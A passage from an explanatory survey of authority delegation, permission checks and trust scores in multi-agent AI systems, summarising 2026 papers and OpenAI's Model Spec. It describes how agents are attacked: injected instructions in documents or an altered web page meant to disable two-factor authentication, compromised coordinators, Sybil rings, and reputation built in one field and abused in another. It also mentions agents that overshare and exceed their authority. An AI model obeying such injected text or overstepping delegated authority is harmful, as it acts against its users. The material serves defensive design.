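In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) state a more general version of the same limit. Their theorems include that delegation never expands authority beyond the original grant, and that data cannot widen authority. If a document tells an agent to "also copy Bob" into an email, that text is data and does not give the agent permission to do so. Likewise, the second agent's message cannot give the third agent a new permission. Each theorem rests on an explicit assumption about how the system works, and Wei and Xiong have not measured how well their design performs in practice.

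Wei and Xiong's account of how restrictions get lost is especially relevant to the deletion. A policy that allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice may become a credential that allows it to send email, and the email service may then check only that the credential is valid. Every check succeeds, but none enforces the original restriction. In the same way, "delete the test records once they are backed up" could become "may delete records" in the database's list of permissions. Intersection doesn't help at that point, because the intersection of "may delete records" with itself is still "may delete records". It preserves only the limits that the system's vocabulary can express. Wei and Xiong propose attaching labels that carry the restrictions. They show that nothing is lost if every system translates the labels faithfully, but most of the difficulty is in getting different companies'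 systems to do that.

A limit on each agent also doesn't impose the same limit on the whole job. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents, each allowed to make one purchase, will buy two things. If the coordinator splits the deletion between two agents and allows each to remove up to 1,000 records, together they can remove 2,000. A shared limit requires each agent to reserve its part of the total before acting, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

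Permissions can also outlast the conditions that justified them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a chain in which an attacker takes over the first agent, the coordinator, after it has delegated work. The later agents still have valid credentials, so a system that checks only those credentials would let them continue. The paper therefore separates the authority an agent has received, D, from the part it may currently use, E, which must always be a subset of D. A warning about the coordinator can suspend the third agent's right to delete but not its right to read. If the system cannot determine whether the coordinator has been compromised, it denies the request. Warnings also travel back up the chain, so a malicious document that reaches the third agent can lead the system to reassess the coordinator's part of the job.

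Doubts about an agent can therefore reduce its permissions, and removing those doubts can restore them, but no amount of trust can extend E beyond D. Khan and Syed support their design with worked examples rather than experiments, and they assume that something else detects the attack.

### OpenAI's rules for its own models

Developers of AI models have to decide what their models should do with such messages when no outside system checks permissions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, application developers and users. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions and default guidelines. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority,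 so the model should treat instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some to them.

One of OpenAI's examples works much like an intersection. A developer tells a customer service assistant not to offer free shipping, and to follow the customer's quoted preferences on style but ignore any that affect substance. The preferences include saying "Thank you for shopping at Acme!" and granting any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should thank the customer but refuse the discount, because the developer gave the quoted text authority over style, and nothing in the text can extend that authority to prices.

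The Model Spec has no separate category for messages from other agents, so their authority depends on the category the application assigns them. If the second agent's message reaches the third as tool output, it has no authority. But developers can also use the user category for any data they want to supply, and if the application puts the same message there without quotation marks, it has the authority of a user's instruction by default. A designer who wants reports of approval to count only as reports should therefore deliver them as tool output or quoted text.

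For longer tasks, the Model Spec requires an agreed scope that covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. An agent that delegates work has to ensure that its sub-agents, and any sub-agents they use, stay within the same scope and obey any later order to stop. This satisfies the rule that authority must not grow, but it is looser than Muruaga's approach, which intersects the delegated authority with each agent's role. The third agent could receive the coordinator's permission to edit customer records without needing it.

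OpenAI's rules for testimony don't use numbers. Under them, a model should follow instructions in tool output if they are clearly intended and carry little risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask about those that may be intended but could have serious side effects. It should also ask before any action that could have bad consequences when it is unclear where the instruction came from. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The assistant should check with the user first, even though she delegated authority to the page. By these rules, the third agent should ask before the deletion, which is also the result from subjective logic with a threshold of 0.95.

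These rules guide the model's own judgement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow them fully. Muruaga's objection to instructions like "always ask before deleting" also applies here, though perhaps with less force, since OpenAI trains its models on the rules rather than only putting them in a prompt. External checks cover different failures. They can stop a model that ignores its rules, but they can't detect that "old records" is missing the word "test" unless somebody has written that limit into the permissions.

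### Long chains of honest agents

If trust falls at every hop, large teams of agents may become unworkable even when every agent is honest and careful. If each relay is 99% reliable, multiplying the reliabilities gives 0.951 after five relays and 0.941 after six, so a system with a threshold of 0.95 would reject an instruction after the sixth. Dividing a job among more specialised agents lengthens the chain, which would lower trust even if each agent were just as reliable. Multiplication may also underestimate the chain's reliability, because agents that run on the same AI model may misread the same messages, so their failures coincide.

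Much of this difficulty disappears when the agents separate permission from testimony. A signed list of permissions doesn't lose reliability as agents pass it along, so the sixth agent can rely on it as safely as the first. If the user signs instructions that specify exactly which records to delete and when, the agents in between don't have to report those details. Anything they relay in ordinary prose, such as a reason or an exception, still loses reliability at each hop.

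For the rest, the third agent can go back to the user, which resets the decay. It should ask about the act rather than the message. If it asks "Did you approve deleting the old records?", she may say yes while thinking of the test records. A better question is whether she wants to delete 41,200 customer records that have no backup.

The question has to reach her by a route that the relays cannot alter. If the third agent sends it back through the second agent and the coordinator, and the answer returns the same way, the exchange involves four relays. If each has a 0.9 chance of being faithful, the chance that all four are is only 0.66.

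Asking also has a downside, since the user may be asleep or busy. Suppose a right deletion gains 1 and a wrong one loses 19, as before, and her answer is reliable. At a belief of 0.81, deleting at once has an expected value of 0.81 − 0.19 × 19, or −2.8, while asking is worth 0.81 minus the loss from interrupting her. The third agent should therefore ask if that loss is less than 0.81, and otherwise leave the records alone. Asking can be better even above the threshold. At a belief of 0.99, deleting at once is worth 0.80 and asking is worth 0.99 minus the loss from interrupting her, so asking is still better if that loss is less than 0.19.

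However, OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything, and an approval that a user gives without reading the request is poor evidence of what she wants. The agents can do all the reversible work first, such as finding the records, checking the backup and preparing a list, and then ask her once before the permanent deletion.

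Her answer confirms that the instruction came from her and what she meant by it, but it authorizes only what she has the authority to approve. If she confirms that she wants the customer records deleted but has no right to delete them, the third agent has to refuse or find someone who has that right.

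## Trust scores in networks of AI agents

The coordinator has to choose another agent to carry out the deletion. On an open network, where anyone can offer an agent for hire, it may never have dealt with any of the candidates. Several designs from 2026 provide trust scores for such choices, mostly by adapting the older rules.

### Halving trust at every link

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system in which agents publish signed statements about one another's abilities, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each statement is a link in a trust network. An agent looking for a weather forecaster, for example, starts from agents that its operator already trusts and follows the links to the candidates.

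The system multiplies the strengths along each path, as the product rule does, and halves the result once for every link, so a path of n links whose strengths multiply to w has a value of w/2ⁿ. It ignores paths with more than four links or a value below 0.01, and combines the rest by noisy-OR. Halving lowers trust even when the intermediary is fully trusted. It also applies to direct links, so complete confidence based on direct experience gives a value of only 0.5.

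| Evidence about a candidate, with every link at 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|
| One direct link | 0.45 |
| One path of two links | 0.20 |
| Three separate paths of two links | 0.49 |
| Five separate paths of two links | 0.68 |
| Fifteen separate paths of four links | 0.47 |

Trust falls much faster along each path than under the plain product, but three second-hand recommendations still outweigh direct experience. Decay weakens each path separately and noisy-OR combines them, so anyone who can arrange enough paths can offset the decay. The system also has no negative statements, so even a rating of 0.1 for poor work raises a score from 0.68 to 0.69.

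Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that noisy-OR counts a shared link once for every path that uses it. They calculate that this adds at most 1/16 to the score when two paths of two links share one of them, but the error grows with the number of paths. Suppose ten starting agents all vouch for one intermediary, who vouches for the candidate, and every link has a strength of 1. Noisy-OR gives a score of 0.94. Treating each halved link as a probability of 0.5 and counting the shared link once gives 0.50.

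In the tests, a ring of 20 false identities reached a score of 0.998. The system's main deterrent is a fee of 1,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per identity, but five identities, which cost 5,000 satoshis in total, reached 0.48, more than an honest agent gets from one direct link of 0.9. The tests measured speed and resistance to failures and attacks, not whether agents with high scores did better work.

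Like PGP's depth limit, the four-link limit also saves computing time. A typical search took 3 milliseconds in an artificial network of 100 agents and 2.4 seconds in one of 500. In a network of 50, lowering the limit to three links made searches almost seven times as fast.

### Reputation by topic

A good weather forecaster may be a poor accountant. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, therefore replaces the single score of PageRank, the web-ranking method that EigenTrust resembles, with a list of 384 numbers for each agent. The list represents an arrow whose direction indicates what the agent is known for and whose length indicates how much reputation it has. The system also turns the text of each interaction into a direction. It then updates agent j's reputation R by adding up what j receives from every agent i:

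new Rⱼ = 0.85 × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × transfer(Rᵢ, topic) + 0.15 × Tⱼ + Cⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the share of i's outgoing weight that goes to j, Tⱼ is j's starting reputation and Cⱼ is outside evidence about j. In one version of the transfer rule, only the part of i's reputation that lies in the direction of the interaction passes to j. A respected medical agent that hires a programmer passes on little, because its reputation is for medicine. Each hop also keeps at most 0.85 of the trust, so trust that goes round a ring of five agents returns at most 0.44 of its original amount.

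Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields, with 682 interactions. The system had the content of only 70 interactions and inferred the topics of the rest from the agents' profiles. For each of ten search requests, Seliuchenko measured what share of the top five agents belonged to the right field. The five transfer rules scored between 62% and 78%, and four kinds of attack lowered the best result by at most four percentage points.

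The test had only 50 places, five for each of ten requests, so four points amount to two agents. An agent counted as correct if it belonged to the right field, regardless of the quality of its work. The test therefore shows that TrustFlow can distinguish accountants from weather forecasters, but not that it can identify the better accountants. There is some evidence that it ranks dishonest agents low, since two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 despite flooding the network with interactions.

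*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MG-EigenTrust, which runs EigenTrust separately in each topic and connects the topics through the restart. MG-EigenTrust divides the restart share among agents according to how much money each has staked on its good behaviour and how well it has done in similar topics, instead of returning the share to fixed pre-trusted peers. An agent whose reputation varies widely between topics gets less. An agent loses some of its stake if someone proves that it gave bad service.

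Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents across five topics. The attackers first earned good reputations by writing code, then did bad work when reviewing code for security flaws.

| How the network chose agents | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.218 |
| EigenTrust with one score for all topics | 0.376 |
| EigenTrust with a separate score for each topic | 0.216 |
| MG-EigenTrust | 0.029 |
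| MG-EigenTrust without weighting by topic similarity | 0.029 |
| MG-EigenTrust without penalties | 0.333 |

A single score did worse than random choice because attackers kept their good reputation when they moved to the new topic. Separate scores for each topic removed this problem but were no better than random choice. MG-EigenTrust did far better, but almost entirely because of its penalties. Without them it did worse than separate scores, perhaps because its connections between topics again let attackers carry their reputation from one topic to another. The version with separate scores also had fixed, honest pre-trusted peers, so the comparison isn't perfect.

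The penalties require proof of bad service, which was always available in the main simulation. When only a quarter of bad services could be proved, the attack success rate rose to 0.087. The system also wrongly flagged 55% of innocent agents. Zhang and colleagues say real use would require better thresholds and a way to appeal.

### Borrowing evidence between skills

Separate scores have a cost, because each rests on less evidence. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how much evidence about one skill should count towards another. Suppose an agent has passed one of two tests in accounting and 18 of 20 in making payments, a related skill. Its separate score for accounting is 0.50, based on only two tests, and its overall score is 19/22, or 0.86. A compromise is to count each payments test as a fraction β of an accounting test:

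(1 + 18β)/(2 + 20β)

With β = 0.1, the accounting score is 0.70.

In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, this compromise worked best when agents had very different strengths, the skills were related, and there were few tests of each skill. With one test per skill, its average shortfall from the best available agent was 0.107, compared with 0.176 for separate scores. Separate scores did about as well when there were many tests, and one overall score was enough when the agents were similar.

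The gain on real agents was small. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The best agent overall scored 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each app raised the score to 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010. These gains may be too high, because Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agents and to score them. This guaranteed that choosing by app would do at least as well as choosing one agent, so some of the gain may be luck.

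Borrowing also lets an agent use success in an easy skill to win work in a harder one. If the agent in the example had no accounting tests, the formula would become 18β/20β, which is 0.90 for any β above zero, so making β smaller gives no protection. On two related AppWorld skills, Xia and Wang showed that an agent with no record in the second skill could raise the shortfall from 0 to 0.94. Refusing to borrow until an agent has at least one direct test brought the shortfall back to 0, although a determined attacker could still get round this rule with more effort.

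Part of the problem is that the formula ignores uncertainty. Starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the (k + 1)/(N + 2) estimate for forwarded packets, would help. With β = 0.1, an agent whose only record is one perfect payments test would then score 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, for accounting instead of 1. An attacker could still raise the score to 0.75, but would need twenty perfect payments tests to do so.

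Xia and Wang also explain that a network like this may not need chains of trust, because software checks whether each AppWorld task succeeded. A verified record is therefore worth the same whoever passes it on. A relay can withhold records, but it doesn't pass on an opinion that the recipient would need to discount. Chains of trust matter when software can't check the outcome, as with the quality of a summary or a translation.

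### Trust that fades with time

Other designs do not allow borrowed trust. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that manages a memory shared by several agents. When two agents record conflicting facts, the software averages three scores for each fact: how recent it is, how strong its verified evidence is, and how often the agent that recorded it has been right in that field. If the averages differ by less than 0.05, the software keeps both facts.

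Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.5 in each new field, whatever its scores in other fields. This prevents attackers from using a reputation earned in one field to gain trust in another, but an excellent coding agent that is also good at medicine has to earn trust in medicine separately.

An agent's trust in a field also drifts back towards 0.5, covering half the remaining distance every 30 days:

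| Trust at the start | After 30 days | After 60 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Old successes are weak evidence about an agent that may have changed since, so it makes sense for a high trust score to fall toward neutral over time. Letting a low score rise toward neutral is riskier, because an agent that has often been wrong can then regain a neutral score by staying inactive.

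Fading depends on the age of the evidence behind a link, while per-hop decay depends on the number of intermediaries. If Alice hasn't dealt with Bob for a year, her trust in him may have faded almost completely, even though there are no intermediaries between them. A message that passes through ten agents in a second loses no trust to age, but any of them may have garbled it. A model can include both effects. For example, under the product rule, two links with trust 0.9 give 0.81 when fresh, but 0.49 after each has faded to 0.7.

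Jlassi and colleagues compared their software with the common practice of keeping whichever fact arrived last. On 3,456 artificial cases, keeping the latest fact meant choosing a wrong fact over an available correct one in 23.3% of decisions, compared with 12.7% for the software. The software's rate was 15.5% when every agent's trust was fixed at 0.5, so learning whom to trust reduced mistakes somewhat. Learning whom to trust also raised the share of cases the software settled from 33% to 58%.

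On 495 real questions, the rate of such mistakes fell from 12.2% to 3.9%, but trust did not contribute to the drop, because every agent had the same trust value. The software settled only 21% of these cases, compared with 89% for keeping the latest fact. None of the tests varied the speed of fading or compared separate fields with shared ones, so they give no evidence for or against either rule.

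### The weakest part of one agent

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, apply something close to the minimum rule within a single agent. They score the agent on the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others, and its compliance with institutional rules. They combine these scores with a mean that gives extra weight to low values, and allow a risky action only if the result is high enough.

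In the limit, this mean becomes the minimum. With the simulation's settings and equal weights, it is at most 1.31 times the lowest score. An agent with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.78, but this mean gives it at most 0.39. The rule suits cases where one fault is enough to cause harm. For example, a polite, cooperative agent that invents facts shouldn't have permission to delete records. But the rule combines scores for different aspects of one agent, not for the links in a chain, so it doesn't determine how far to trust a message that several agents have relayed.

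The evidence comes from a numerical simulation of one agent, with no language model. Partway through, the reliability of the agent's claims dropped from about 0.9 to 0.3 while its behaviour stayed good. The system withdrew the agent's permission after 3.1 steps on average, whereas a system that tracked only behaviour would not have reacted.

That speed may not be a good sign, because with the simulation's settings, three steps would lower the agent's score for reliable claims only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The combined score must already have been close to the threshold, so an honest agent could have lost its permission after a few unlucky checks. The simulation also assumes that a working test exists for each of the five aspects, but detecting a confident false claim is probably much harder than combining the scores afterwards.

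### How language models judge a chain

An agent built on a language model could also read the recommendations and judge for itself. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on small artificial networks. In one task, a single chain led from one party to another, with a trust level from 1 to 5 on each link. An answer counted as correct only if it equalled the lowest level on the chain. The task therefore tested whether models apply the minimum rule, not whether they reduce trust at each hop.

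Seven of the models tried this task without guidance and were right between 5% and 57% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%. After the researchers told them the rule, six scored between 93% and 100%, while GPT-3.5, the oldest, scored 50%.

Some models may have scored low without guidance because they preferred the product rule, not because they misunderstood trust. That preference can't fully explain the low scores, because a simple decay formula gave the expected answer 79% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5% is worse than guessing, perhaps because it assigned no trust where there was no direct link. A designer who wants agents to follow a particular rule should evidently state it in the agents' instructions. Stating the rule was less effective on the task where several chains met, and the same models scored between 26% and 96% even with the explanation.

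Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models to predict about 1,000 ratings in each of five real networks. Each prompt contained some nearby ratings and three worked examples. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with the best graph neural networks, which are models trained on the network's own ratings:

| Network | DeepSeek-V3, three examples | Best graph network, three examples | Best graph network, 80% of ratings |
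|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato, a site for software developers | 67% | 52% | 74% |
| PGP | 85% | 71% | 87% |
| Epinions | 88% | 78% | 88% |

On two networks of Bitcoin traders, DeepSeek-V3 also did about as well as the best fully trained model. Language models therefore look useful for a new network that has few ratings. But they take several seconds for each pair, while a trained graph network can evaluate thousands in under a second. As in the older tests on Epinions, a correct prediction doesn't show that the trust was justified.

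False ratings could mislead the models. Reversing 30% of the ratings near each pair in one of the Bitcoin networks lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 11 percentage points, or by 22 points when the false ratings also looked recent. Favouring recent evidence helps a model detect that someone has changed, but it also gives recent false ratings more influence.

In these tests, the models read lists of ratings rather than messages from other agents. Nipu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which greater trust between language-model agents improved their work but also made them share too much information and exceed their authority. Nipu and colleagues also cite experiments in which harmful instructions given to one agent in a debate spread to the others.

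The formulas for relays require the rate at which an agent garbles messages it passes on, and neither finding gives that rate. A designer could measure it by sending messages with known content through chains of different lengths, which would also show whether the agents tend to fail on the same messages.
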